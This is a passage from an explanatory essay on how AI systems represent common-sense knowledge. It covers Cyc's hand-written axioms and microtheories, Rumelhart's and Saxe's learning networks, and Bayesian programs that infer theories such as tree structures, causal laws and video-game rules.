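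Cyc's staff needed a way to record that different kinds of living thing don't overlap, for example that no moose is a mouse. They could not feasibly write a separate statement for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds, because that would take around a hundred million statements. Instead, they used the standard biological classification and added one rule, which was to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. This is a small, clear example of what Marcus and Davis mean by a theory that organises facts.

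Lenat and Marcus work through an inference in which the stated fact is that a person sees their daughter take her first step. The question is whether the person is smiling. Six common-sense axioms supply the answer:

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so this person loves her.
2. Someone who sees an event knows who did what, so the person knows that she took her first step, which is a significant accomplishment.
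3. People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so the person is happy.
4. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling.

In logic, the axiom that people love their children looks like this:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

One of Cyc's rules is that, for any x and y, if x is a person and x is a parent of y, then x loves y. The variables make the rule apply even to parents nobody has entered into the system. To conclude that a person is smiling, for example, Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling and derives a contradiction. It records each step, so it can print the whole chain of reasoning when someone asks why.

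Nearly all the axioms are true only by default. Not every parent loves their children, for example, so the chain gives a strong argument that the person is smiling, but not a proof. Often there are arguments on both sides, and further rules rank them. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most people in the city of Vitoria speak Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard from Vitoria, the software ranks the argument that he speaks Basque higher because it is more specific.

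Ranking does not help when conflicting claims are each correct in their own setting, such as the claims that there are Jedi in *Star Wars* and none in the real world. Cyc keeps such claims apart in microtheories, which are bundles of assertions that share assumptions, such as a date, a place or somebody's beliefs. There are about 10,000 named microtheories, and the specific ones build on the general ones. The microtheory for Canadian professional hockey, for example, is a special case of those for hockey, professional sports and the real world. This also saves space and time, because assertions in the microtheory for 2023 don't have to include the year. When an argument needs premises from two microtheories, though, Cyc needs more rules to decide where the conclusion holds.

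Lenat and Feigenbaum had decided early on that a large body of knowledge needs only local consistency, and noted that physicists had worked for decades with conflicting wave and particle models of light. People's knowledge may well be only locally consistent too, like that of diSessa's student, who had two accounts of a thrown ball. But a microtheory need not be a theory in Marcus and Davis's sense, because its assertions share a setting but may not explain one another.

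### Hayes's physics of everyday life

In "The Naive Physics Manifesto" (1978), Patrick Hayes had proposed a different project, a formal theory of everything ordinary people know about the physical world, in reasonable detail and in one common framework. He wanted the theory to be dense, with many facts for each concept, because a concept gets its meaning from its connections to others. For example, "inside" has little meaning in a system that has no claims about containers, walls and openings. Davis (1998) examines Hayes's proposal in "The Naive Physics Perplex".

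This is why Hayes wanted to formalise whole clusters of concepts at once, such as liquids, support, or inside and outside. Each member of a committee would take one cluster, and the committee would meet from time to time to fit the results together. Nobody would write a program until the theory was largely complete. Hayes thought that people who get a program working are tempted to believe that the knowledge in it must be right.

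Lenat and Feigenbaum knew of Hayes's approach and decided against it. They planned to gather whatever encyclopedia writers assumed their readers knew about water, and contrasted this with attempts to capture "a deeper theory of Water". Hayes's plan was closer than theirs to what Marcus and Davis say intelligence needs.

It was also the one that hardly anyone carried out. The committee never met, and Davis, counting generously, could think of no more than a dozen AI researchers who had done this kind of work. The main reason was the size of the job, but it was also unclear what belonged in the theory. Hayes told Davis that he had once spent two hours arguing about whether a picture on a wall counts as being "in" the room. Davis adds that it is hard to decide how general the theory should be. It could include a separate rule that thinner dough makes more cookies, or it could derive this from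 general claims about volume, area and thickness. The general claims also explain why a can of paint covers a small area more thickly than a large one, but they seem less like something an untaught person believes.

Davis stopped trying to record what people believe and aimed instead for the right answers to common-sense questions. He proposed doing this one "microworld" at a time, each a small, exactly defined range of physical behaviour. One of his examples contains solid objects and a liquid that cannot overlap with them, much like the later axioms about the kettle. Even so, the work was slow and delicate. Davis agreed that someone should find ways for a machine to learn such knowledge, but he found the idea "too terrifying to contemplate".

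### What Cyc achieved

Cyc showed that hand-written general claims can yield facts that nobody entered. For example, it can work out how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had. Lenat and Marcus say that it often produces hundred-step arguments within seconds.

Lenat and Marcus's most interesting example comes from work with the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital. Statistics on patients' genes and diseases contain many meaningless correlations. Given a mutation and a disease, Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could connect them, for instance from the mutation to a nearby gene, from the gene to a protein, and so on to bone loss and early osteoporosis. Such a chain usually implied something else, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could look for in the patients' records. The chain thus did what people want from a theory, which is to explain one observation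 and predict another. Lenat and Marcus don't say how many of the predictions came true.

MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes a more ordinary use of Cyc, a system that would find patients for clinical studies and give its reasons for choosing each one. The CIA and Goldman Sachs also tried Cyc, according to Stanford Magazine's *He taught AI the facts of life*. In the same article, Ramanathan Guha, a Google engineer who worked on Cyc in its early years, credits it with widely used techniques for representing context and organising hierarchies.

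The second stage, learning by reading, never took over from the first. By 1995 the team had entered about 10,000 axioms per person-year. Liu's total of 30 million axioms over 2,000 person-years gives about 15,000 per person-year. These figures are rough, but the rate would have risen enormously if Cyc had started to teach itself. Lenat and Marcus still describe a process in which a person checks every axiom. *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), an overview by Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, subtitles its section on understanding natural language "The Next Frontier".

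Cyc offers little evidence about learning from few examples, because its staff did most of the learning. It can answer new questions, but often only after someone has translated them into its logical language.

### Rival explanations of the shortfall

Outsiders have had trouble finding out what went wrong with Cyc. Davis and Marcus, in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), asked for a systematic description and evaluation of it. Other researchers could then learn from its mistakes if it had run into difficulties, or stop worrying that they were reinventing it if it was useless. Liu complains about the secrecy of the company behind Cyc and finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence. Cyc never took part in the public tests in which other systems compete.

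Lenat's explanation in the 1990s was that Cyc did not yet have enough knowledge. He first thought a million rules would be enough, then two million, then four. By the time WIRED interviewed him for *CYC-O*, he wanted to add another 20 to 40 million pieces of common knowledge over the next decade. No failure could disprove this explanation, because the threshold can always be raised. Cyc now has tens of millions of axioms and still lacks general intelligence, so a simple lack of knowledge looks like the least likely cause.

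There is much better evidence that inference was too slow. In principle, a general theorem prover could use every statement in Cyc. Lenat disclosed in 2023 that the prover had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and that his team had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier. Cyc relied instead on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast on one kind of problem. One of these stores chains of locations in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without working through every step. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the staff asked human experts how they avoided long chains of reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer.

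Cyc's history shows that a system can contain a general theory and still be unable to use it in a reasonable time. This is strong evidence against Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1987 assumption that intelligence would need no sophisticated new methods for controlling reasoning.

Marcus was more concerned about brittleness. He admired Cyc's reasoning about the characters' motives in *Romeo and Juliet*, but knowledge engineers had first translated the story into logic by hand. In *The Next Decade in AI* he suspected that Cyc's success depended heavily on exactly how they had translated it. This dependence on hand translation seems to be the more basic problem, because a system that can't read needs human help with every new situation, however fast it reasons, and can't reach the stage at which reading was supposed to replace hand-coding.

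The last explanation is that Cyc should have learned from data. Cycorp did use some machine learning, and its publications include papers from 2016 to 2018 on learning where to search in a large knowledge base, but people supplied most of the knowledge. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum had mocked the wish for a learning program that could start from scratch, or for a neural network that was "big enough". Language models have since come close to what they mocked. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), which came out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers, acknowledges that these models do very well on tasks that need knowledge of the world, although their knowledge is mostly implicit.

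So machines could learn from text without anyone first writing down common sense. This removes the main reason for thinking that people must enter theories by hand. Intelligence may still need theories, but training may produce something like them.

### Cyc and language models together

Lenat and Marcus drew a different lesson in 2023 and proposed joining Cyc to a language model. Cyc reasoned soundly but was poor at language. ChatGPT, at the time, could say that Romeo kills himself at the end of Romeo and Juliet, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Cyc could check a language model's claims, give auditable reasons for them, and draw further conclusions from a conversation. It could also generate millions or billions of common-sense statements for language models to train on, such as that people believe cats can breathe. The language model would translate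 English into Cyc's logical language, which would remove the bottleneck of hand-coding.

Lenat and Marcus had tried using GPT-3 to translate English into formulas. When they asked it to express a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, it produced a plausible-looking formula in which the date did the touching. They hoped that Cyc could correct such mistakes with less effort than it would need to translate English on its own.

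Other researchers preferred the general idea to Cyc itself. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) objects that Cyc is proprietary and complex, and proposes replacing it with another form of explicit reasoning. The workshop researchers also wanted a new knowledge resource, partly because robots need common sense to plan tasks.

Many of the hybrids researchers have built are more modest. Some researchers have turned the entries of a knowledge graph (a network of things and the relations between them) into sentences and fine-tuned language models on them, a small version of the plan to train on Cyc's output. *Reasoning in Action* (2026) describes a conversational system that retrieves common-sense knowledge while it reasons. The survey *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026) describes GNN-RAG, which uses another kind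 of neural network to help a language model draw on a knowledge graph.

In these systems the neural networks do most of the reasoning, using material from the symbolic store, whereas Lenat and Marcus wanted Cyc to do much of the reasoning itself. Knowledge graphs also lack the variables that Cyc needs to represent a rule such as "all parents love their children". Lenat and Marcus dismissed such restricted languages as "baby-talk". GPT-6 Astra's symbolic models of unfamiliar games are closer to what Marcus had in mind, but Astra builds them as it plays and has no store of hand-written axioms like Cyc's.

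## A small neural network that learns about plants and animals

A system like Cyc can infer that canaries move because people have entered the statements that canaries are animals and that animals move. In the 1960s, Ross Quillian stored such facts in a hierarchy, in which canaries inherit the properties of birds, and birds inherit those of animals. In the late 1980s, the psychologist David Rumelhart built a small neural network that made similar inferences using only adjustable connections and a set of examples, without a hierarchy or any general statements.

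In *Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2003) developed Rumelhart's network into the strongest early reply to the theory view of concepts. They trace the idea to Geoffrey Hinton, whose 1981 network passed properties from one thing to another by similarity instead of along links. Hinton had to design the network's internal patterns by hand. A few years later, back-propagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error, made this unnecessary.

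The psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland admired the experiments that the theory view had inspired, but complained that nobody had explained what a theory is in terms of mental processing, how memory stores one, or how it guides learning. In *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (2008) they focused on the findings that had turned psychologists away from similarity-based explanations in the 1980s, such as the greater coherence of some categories, and tried to explain them without theories.

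### From broad distinctions to fine ones

Rumelhart's network has one input unit for each of eight things: a pine, an oak, a rose, a daisy, a robin, a canary, a sunfish and a salmon. Four more input units stand for the relations "is a", "is", "can" and "has". Switching on "canary" and "can" amounts to asking what a canary can do, and the network should then switch on the output units for growing, moving, flying and singing.

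The network has two layers between input and output. The item units feed a representation layer, where each item produces its own pattern of activity. This pattern and the relation feed a hidden layer, which drives the outputs. Each item has its own input unit, so a canary's input is no more similar to a robin's than to an oak's. Any similarity between the items' internal patterns has to come from training on their properties.

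Training starts with small random weights, so the eight patterns are nearly alike at first. The network then goes through all the items and relations many times. The patterns for plants and animals separate first, then birds separate from fish and trees from flowers, and the individual species separate last. McClelland noticed that this resembled the order in which Frank Keil had found that children's concepts develop, which led him to take the network seriously as a psychological model.

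The model also suggested why people lose knowledge in roughly the opposite order. In semantic dementia, a rare brain disease, patients lose fine distinctions before broad ones, and Rogers and McClelland's network did the same when they damaged its connections. (They had hoped that Rumelhart would join this work, but he developed the disease himself.)

They explain the order of learning by "coherent covariation", the tendency of certain properties, such as wings, feathers and flying, to occur together across many items. Correcting a mistake about a robin's wings also tends to improve the network's answers about a canary's wings and about both birds' feathers. A robin shares redness with a rose but little else, so corrections for redness and for other properties change the network's internal patterns in conflicting ways. Properties that vary together therefore shape these patterns early, and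 the network learns isolated ones later.

Rogers and McClelland use covariation among features in place of a theory. Murphy and Medin had argued that similarity explains nothing until something selects the features that matter, and covariation can do some of that selecting. It might even explain why older children in Keil's raccoon study disregard the dyed fur. They may have learned that an animal's parentage predicts far more about it than its colour does.

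### Why the broad distinctions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out exactly how such learning proceeds in a simpler network. Theirs is a deep linear network, which only multiplies and adds. It turns an item x into predicted properties ŷ through two tables of weights, W₁ and W₂:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

A single table could compute everything these two can, but the extra layer changes how the network learns.

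The training data can be written as a table of items and properties. The table below slightly enlarges an example from Saxe and colleagues. A 1 means that the item has the property.

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
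| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits any such table into layers, or modes, that add up to the original. Each mode links a pattern across the items to a pattern across the properties. The mode's singular value, s, measures the link's strength.

In this small case simple counting gives the singular values. Each item has three properties, shares two with its closest relative and shares one with each of the other two items. To find the square of a mode's singular value, take any item in the mode, add the properties it shares with items on its own side (including itself), and subtract those it shares with items on the opposite side:

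- What all four items share: 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, so s = √7, or about 2.65.
- Animals against plants: 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, so s = √3, or about 1.73.
- Canary against salmon: 3 − 2 = 1, so s = 1.
- Oak against rose: 3 − 2 = 1, so s = 1.

Saxe and colleagues proved that a network that starts with small random weights and learns slowly picks up each mode separately. (They also assume that the inputs themselves are nearly uncorrelated, as they are when each item has its own input unit.) If a(t) is how much of a mode the network has learned by time t, then

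a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a₀ is the tiny amount present at the start, and τ sets the time scale, which depends on the learning rate. The curve is an S-shaped sigmoid that stays almost flat at first, then climbs steeply and levels off at s, because the rate of learning at any moment is 2a(s − a)/τ. While a is close to zero, each layer passes little on to the other, so learning is slow. As both layers grow, they speed up each other's learning. Learning slows again as a approaches s, because little error is left to correct.

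To come within a small distance ε of its final value, a mode needs a time of about

t = (τ/s)·ln(s/ε)

The learning time is inversely proportional to the mode's strength, apart from the logarithm, which changes little. With a₀ = 0.001, the network in the example learns half of what all four items share by 1.49τ, half of the difference between animals and plants by 2.15τ, and half of the differences between individuals by 3.45τ.

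Adding the modes one by one gives the network's output for the salmon at each stage.

| Modes learned so far | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Also animals against plants | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Also canary against salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The output for "flies" rises before it falls, although no training example showed a salmon flying. At the intermediate stage the network treats the salmon as an average animal, and half of the animals in its data fly. The stages overlap in practice, so with these settings the output peaks at about 0.38 instead of 0.5. Saxe and colleagues compare this with young children who insist that worms have bones, which they cannot have learned from experience. Psychologists had cited such errors as evidence against the idea that children simply accumulate associations.

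A network with only one table of weights doesn't make these errors. It learns all its modes at nearly the same time, so there is no period when it has learned "animal" but not "salmon".

The mathematics also makes coherent covariation precise. Suppose that K₁ items share a set of K₂ properties, hidden in a world of N₁ items and N₂ properties. Each property in the set occurs with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

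C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] · K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂)

The network does not learn a category whose coherence, C, is 1 or less. Above 1, the higher C is, the better the network learns the category. If the term in square brackets equals 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties has a C of about 1.26, which is high enough for the network to learn it. The network learns which properties define the category and which items belong to it at the same time, without being given either. This largely answers Murphy and Medin's complaint about the prototype view.

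The network's learning only partly matches human learning. People usually find it easiest to name things at a middle level, and call a robin a bird before they call it a robin or an animal. In the network, the broadest distinction in an ordinary hierarchy always has the advantage. Saxe and colleagues can give the middle level an advantage only by assuming that categories at that level are unusually different from one another. They also point out that the naming studies involve older children, and that infants who cannot yet speak do seem to learn broad distinctions first.

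### New facts that fit and new facts that do not

Once the network has organised its items, it generalises a new fact about one item to others. If someone teaches it that canaries have a certain enzyme, its output for the enzyme in another item depends on how much that item's internal pattern overlaps with the canary's. Early in training, when the network has learned only what all four items share, this output is the same for every item. Once it has also separated animals from plants, the output is 1 for the salmon and 0.21 for the oak. After full training, these fall to 0.37 and 0.14. Children's generalisations also tend to become more specific as they get older.

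The network can also infer several properties of a new item from one, as the child does with the iguana. Rumelhart's method was to keep the trained weights fixed and adjust only the new item's internal pattern until the network gave the right output for the one known fact. If that fact was that a sparrow is a bird, the network would then indicate that a sparrow can fly and has feathers and wings. In the four-item example, suppose we know only that a new item flies. If we start with a blank pattern and adjust it until the output for "flies" reaches 1, the network gives 0.65 for "moves", 0.51 for "grows", −0.13 for "has roots" and −0.35 for "swims".

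This is good evidence that a system can infer facts it wasn't trained on without storing a general rule. But the network can only infer properties it has learned from other items, and it can only answer questions that use one of its four relations, so it can't work out whether the canary would fit in a teacup.

Permanently adding a new item to a network can damage what it has already learned. *EPS mid-career prize*, a review of research on how people learn words, describes this problem in a network that recognises speech. Its words share the same connections, so teaching it one new word on its own overwrites others. Researchers call this catastrophic interference. The usual remedy is interleaving, in which the network learns the new item gradually, mixed with many old ones. McClelland and his colleagues proposed in 1995 that the brain does something similar, with the hippocampus storing new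 experiences quickly and replaying them to the cortex, which learns slowly.

Yet some new memories become stable quickly. In 2007 Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues trained rats for weeks to find different flavours of food at different places in an arena. The rats then learned two new pairs of flavour and place in a single trial, and still remembered them after the researchers removed the hippocampus two days later. This suggested that the cortex had absorbed the new pairs by then, because it already had a framework, or schema, to fit them into. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways*, a model of how memories move between brain regions, treats such rapid learning as compatible with the slow cortical learning of the 1995 theory.

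In *Integration of new information in memory* (2020), McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Andrew Lampinen used deep linear networks to explain how this could work. They divide a new item into a part that lies along dimensions the network already has and a part that needs a new dimension. The network can learn the familiar part quickly without rehearsing old items, but it has to learn the unfamiliar part slowly, interleaved with old items.

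Suppose we add a sparrow, which grows, moves and flies, to the four-item example. The network already has output weights for this combination of properties because the canary has the same ones. It only needs to connect the sparrow's new input unit to the canary's internal pattern, and this doesn't change what it has learned about the other items.

A Venus flytrap grows, has roots and moves, and no blend of the four known items has exactly these properties. With its output weights unchanged, the network's closest possible output is 1.14 for "grows", 0.57 each for "moves" and "has roots", and 0.29 each for flying, swimming, bark and petals. To do better, it must change output weights that the other items also use. If it trains on the flytrap alone, its outputs for the canary start to rise for roots and fall for flying. Interleaving prevents this because practising each known item corrects these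 unwanted changes. McClelland and his colleagues add that when a new item overlaps with only one branch of the hierarchy, rehearsing the items on that branch is enough.

Such a network can therefore learn from few examples, but only after learning slowly from many. This is a modest version of what Lenat hoped Cyc would show, that a system learns faster once it knows enough. It also supports part of Marcus and Davis's claim, since organised knowledge makes new facts easier to acquire, even when the organisation is only in the weights. Developers of language models face the same problem of fitting in new facts, on a far larger scale.

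### One network for a rule and its exceptions

Useful generalisations usually have exceptions. In the classic case of English verbs, "jump" becomes "jumped", but "go" becomes "went". Rumelhart and McClelland argued in the 1980s that one network could learn both kinds of verb. Steven Pinker, with whom Marcus worked early in his career, replied that people have a rule for regular verbs and a separate memory for irregular ones.

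Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, asked when one learner can both learn a rule and memorise facts. Each training example in their model is a long list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. For most examples, a fixed rule determines the label by weighting the numbers, adding them up and taking the sign of the total. For the remaining fraction ε, a coin toss determines it. These random labels are the "facts", which the learner can only memorise. The training data don't indicate which labels are random.

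Farné and colleagues score the learner separately on applying the rule to new inputs and on recalling the random labels. A simple linear model cannot do well on both. If it found the rule exactly, it would get half of the random labels wrong, because they are unrelated to the rule. Adjusting its weights to fit those labels moves the model away from the rule.

More flexible models can escape this conflict. One kind makes a prediction by comparing a new input with every training example, using a measure of similarity such as

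K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ★²ρ²

Here ρ is the overlap between two inputs, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If each input has a thousand numbers, two unrelated inputs typically overlap by about 0.03, and the square of that is only about 0.001. The model learns the rule through the ρ term, which lets many weak resemblances add up. The ρ² term is negligible until a training input appears again, when it rises to its full size and can supply the memorised label. This lets the model store an exception with very little effect on its other answers. The constants μ₁ and μ★ determine how much of the model's capacity goes to learning the rule and how much goes to memorising labels.

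Farné and colleagues studied a case in which 10% of the labels were random and there were a little over two examples for each number in the input. With so few examples, even the best possible method would misapply the rule to 20.1% of new inputs. A model based on ReLU, a common component of neural networks, got as low as 20.3%. With suitable settings, it also recalled nearly all the random labels and still applied the rule well. Another model, based on a different component called erf, did not do both well, so spare capacity alone is not enough. In experiments with photographs, deeper networks that learned their own internal representations considerably reduced the conflict between recalling random labels and applying the rule.

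This weakens the argument that rules and exceptions need separate mechanisms. But the rule is a single weighted sum, far simpler than a theory of animals. The exceptions are also random by design, whereas real exceptions often make sense. A penguin cannot fly, but its wings are good flippers, and someone who understands how wings work can see how these two facts are connected.

### What the theory view still objects to

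Critics can complain that much of the network's work was done in advance. The training data include selected properties such as "has roots" but leave out ones such as "weighs less than ten tonnes", and the four relations are built in. Rogers and McClelland say that they simplified the model to keep it clear, and that it should not be confused with the real mechanism in the brain. They also tested versions in which each item's input is a pattern across many units instead of a single unit of its own. Saxe and colleagues showed that a network can find three categories in a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 features that looks like noise, but someone still has to supply the features.

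Research on language models has since answered much of this objection, because nobody sorts the models' training text into properties. Sobotka and colleagues described invented creatures in ordinary sentences, and the creatures still ended up in a family tree. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), which cites Saxe and colleagues' work, attributes the hierarchical arrangement of concepts in language models to which words appear together.

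The network also contains no explicit claims. Given the sentence "all animals breathe", Cyc can apply it to every animal at once, but the network must learn about breathing from particular animals. Marcus argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that networks of this kind are also bad at keeping track of individuals. People who hear that a neighbour has won the lottery do not conclude that similar neighbours have probably won too, but a network that generalises by similarity might. Rogers and McClelland devoted an appendix of their book to how a network could tell specific items apart.

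They reply that when people state a general belief or explain a judgement, the statement is another product of the network and need not be what produced the judgement. Rozenblit and Keil's finding that people can explain much less than they expect fits this well. The reply is less convincing for cases like the kettle, where someone can start from a stated principle and work out an answer to a question that is new to them.

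The most serious objection is that the network learns which properties occur together, but not which cause which. It learns that wings and flying go together, but it has no record that birds fly because they have wings. Rogers and McClelland answer that causal knowledge is largely knowledge of what follows what. Their network was trained only on items and lists of properties, but a network trained on sequences of events could learn how objects behave and what happens when something acts on them, and it could use these causal properties like any others.

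They have a point, since a child also learns about causes partly by watching what happens next. But seeing two things happen together often doesn't show which one causes the other, or whether something else causes both. Changing one and seeing whether the other changes can settle this. A person who understands what wings do can predict that a canary with clipped wings will stay on the ground, even if every canary they have met could fly. If a network has learned only from healthy canaries, wings and flight always occur together in its training data, so the data provide no basis for this prediction.

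## Programs that infer a theory from data

People had to write Cyc's explicit general claims, while Rumelhart's network learns from examples but contains no such claims. The cognitive scientists Joshua Tenenbaum, Thomas Griffiths, Charles Kemp and Noah Goodman have tried to combine explicit claims with learning, using programs that work out general claims from data. *How to Grow a Mind* (2011) summarises their approach, which treats a theory as a hypothesis one level above ordinary ones. The theory concerns what sorts of fact to expect, and the learner infers it from the same data it uses to infer the facts.

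Tenenbaum and Niyogi (2003), in *Learning Causal Laws*, argued that an account of human knowledge needs this extra level. People facing a new system do not consider every possible arrangement of causes. For example, a doctor facing a new illness looks for an infection that causes the fever and does not wonder whether the fever caused the infection, because a general law about diseases and symptoms already rules that out.

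### Bayes' rule on two levels

The programs learn by Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after the learner has observed data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) · P(H) / P(D)

P(H), the prior, is how probable the hypothesis was before the data were seen. P(D | H), the likelihood, is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. P(D) is the same for every hypothesis, so a learner that only compares hypotheses can ignore it.

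Suppose a naturalist is considering two theories about birds' eggs. According to the first, each species lays eggs of one colour, which is equally likely to be blue or white. According to the second, every egg is blue or white at random, whatever the species. The naturalist examines two eggs from each of ten species, and the two eggs from each species match in colour. For any one species, the first theory gives the observed pair a probability of 1/2 and the second gives it 1/4. Each matching pair therefore doubles the odds in favour of the first theory. If the two theories were equally likely at the start, the odds after ten species are 1,024 to 1.

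The naturalist now finds a single blue egg from an eleventh species. The probability that the next egg of that species is blue is about 0.9995, although one egg alone would justify hardly any conclusion. The inference has three levels, with the theory at the top, the egg colour of each species in the middle, and the individual eggs at the bottom. The naturalist infers the theory from the eggs of ten species and uses it to predict those of the eleventh, so the theory makes it possible to learn from few examples.

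The scheme also answers Keil's complaint that nobody had said what a theory is. It defines a theory exactly, as whatever determines which lower-level hypotheses are possible and how probable each one is before the data come in. This definition is broad enough to include the egg theory, which does not explain why eggs have colours and which Murphy and Medin would probably not have counted as a theory.

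### Trees, chains and rings

In "The discovery of structural form" (2008), Kemp and Tenenbaum applied the idea to the question of how a learner finds out that animals belong in a tree. Quillian had built the tree into his program. Kemp and Tenenbaum instead gave theirs eight possible forms: a partition into separate groups, a chain, an order, a ring, a hierarchy, a tree, a grid and a cylinder. The program had to choose a form F and also a structure S, meaning a particular arrangement of the items in that form. It looked for the pair with the highest value of

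P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) · P(S | F) · P(F)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(F) is the prior probability of the form, which Kemp and Tenenbaum made equal for all eight forms. P(S | F) is zero if the arrangement does not have that form, and is otherwise higher for arrangements with fewer parts. P(D | S) is high if items close together in the arrangement have similar features.

The formula favours simple forms without a special instruction to do so. In *Induction as model selection*, a commentary on the work, Holyoak (2008) points out that every chain is also a grid, so there are more grids than chains. For example, twelve items can form a chain in about 240 million ways. They can fill a rectangular grid in exactly twice as many ways, because a chain is a grid with one row, and the grids with two or three rows together add the same number again. If each form divides its probability equally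 among its arrangements, a given chain is twice as probable under the chain form as under the grid form. The program should therefore choose a grid with several rows only if it makes the data more than twice as probable as the best chain does.

The program found a tree for animals, a chain for the voting records of US Supreme Court judges, and a ring for colours. It divided prisoners into cliques by friendship and ranked a troop of monkeys by dominance. It selected the form for each set of data without being given the right one in advance. With only a few features of each animal, it sorted the animals into unconnected clusters, and it switched to a tree as the number of features grew. Holyoak notes that children's word meanings seem to develop in a similar way.

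Rumelhart's network also arrives at a tree-like arrangement, but it cannot record that the arrangement is a tree. A learner that does record this only has to find the right branch for a new animal. It can also keep several structures for the same items and choose between them. Kemp and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning*, modelled property induction using four kinds of background structure: taxonomic, spatial, causal, and one for properties that depend on passing a threshold. For example, if salmon have a certain gene, trout are more likely than bears to have it, but if salmon carry a disease, the bears that eat them may well carry it too. The theory that suits the property therefore determines which similarities matter, which answers Murphy and Medin's question.

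This doesn't show that people have such structures in their heads. Holyoak asks in whose mind, if any, the program's model exists. The people of New Guinea had separate names for 136 of the 137 bird species that the biologist Ernst Mayr identified there, so they clearly had the categories. The order of dominance among monkeys is plain to the scientists who study them, but Holyoak doubts that the monkeys represent it explicitly.

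### Why the general law can come first

*Learning a Theory of Causality* (Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum, 2010) showed that a learner can pick up general laws before particular facts, even for something as abstract as the idea of cause and effect.

Goodman and colleagues simulated a learner that observes many small systems, each with four variables that may influence one another. In each system, one variable is an intervention, something that acts on the system from outside, like a person clipping a canary's wings. The learner has to work out what causes what in every system and also discover the general theory of interventions, which has two main laws: nothing inside the system influences an intervention, and an intervention directly influences at most one other variable. They wrote 11 candidate laws in a logical language, some right and others wrong or useless. Combinations of up to five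 laws gave 691 possible theories, and each system had 543 possible causal structures.

Leaving out a detail about how the learner identifies interventions, the likelihood of a theory T is

P(D | T) = ∏ₛ Σ P(Dₛ | Rₛ) · P(Rₛ | T)

Dₛ is the data from system s, and Rₛ is one possible causal structure for that system. The sum Σ runs over all the possible structures, so the learner can judge a theory without knowing any system's correct structure. The product ∏ then multiplies the results for all the systems, as the naturalist did with the ten species. If there are 50 systems, the data from all 50 count for or against the theory, but only a system's own data are direct evidence about its structure.

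In most runs, the learner found the correct theory with fewer than 30 observations of each system, before it had worked out most of the individual structures. With about 60, it found those structures as well as a learner given the correct theory from the start. Goodman and colleagues call this the "blessing of abstraction". The effect depends on observing many different systems. The learner gained much less from the same total number of observations when they all came from five systems, but with 500 systems it did well after only three observations of each.

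This bears on Marcus's suspicion that a machine must start with a framework for causality. The simulation suggests that an innate framework would save a good learner little time, and that knowledge which appears early in childhood need not be innate. But the learner had a lot of help, including a language that could express the correct theory and the ability to consider every possibility in turn, which no child could do. It also had a cue that identified interventions, much as a baby may feel the difference between moving a toy and watching it move. Cues that identified only half of the interventions were enough, but learning was extremely slow without any cue. Goodman and colleagues propose that people are born with a powerful general ability to learn and represent theories, plus a few simple perceptual cues, a position they call "minimal nativism".

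### A program that learns video games

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tested explicit theories against human learners. They recruited 300 people and prepared 90 simple video games, each with four to six levels. Players knew which keyboard keys they could press but had to work out the rules and the goal. Every object was a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key or a door from its picture.

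The program EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent) forms a theory of each game with three parts: the classes of object and how each moves, what happens when two objects touch, and the conditions for winning and losing. A theory might include the claims that the player needs a key to pass through a door and wins when no blue blocks are left. EMPA uses Bayes' rule to find the theory that best explains what has happened so far, then plans by simulating its moves inside that theory. If it has not yet learned what happens when two kinds of object touch, it plans moves to bring them together.

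Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with people and with Double DQN, a neural network that learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. (This method, reinforcement learning with a many-layered network, had beaten people at many classic Atari games, but only after tens or hundreds of hours of play.) They measured efficiency as

κ = (levels completed / levels in game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

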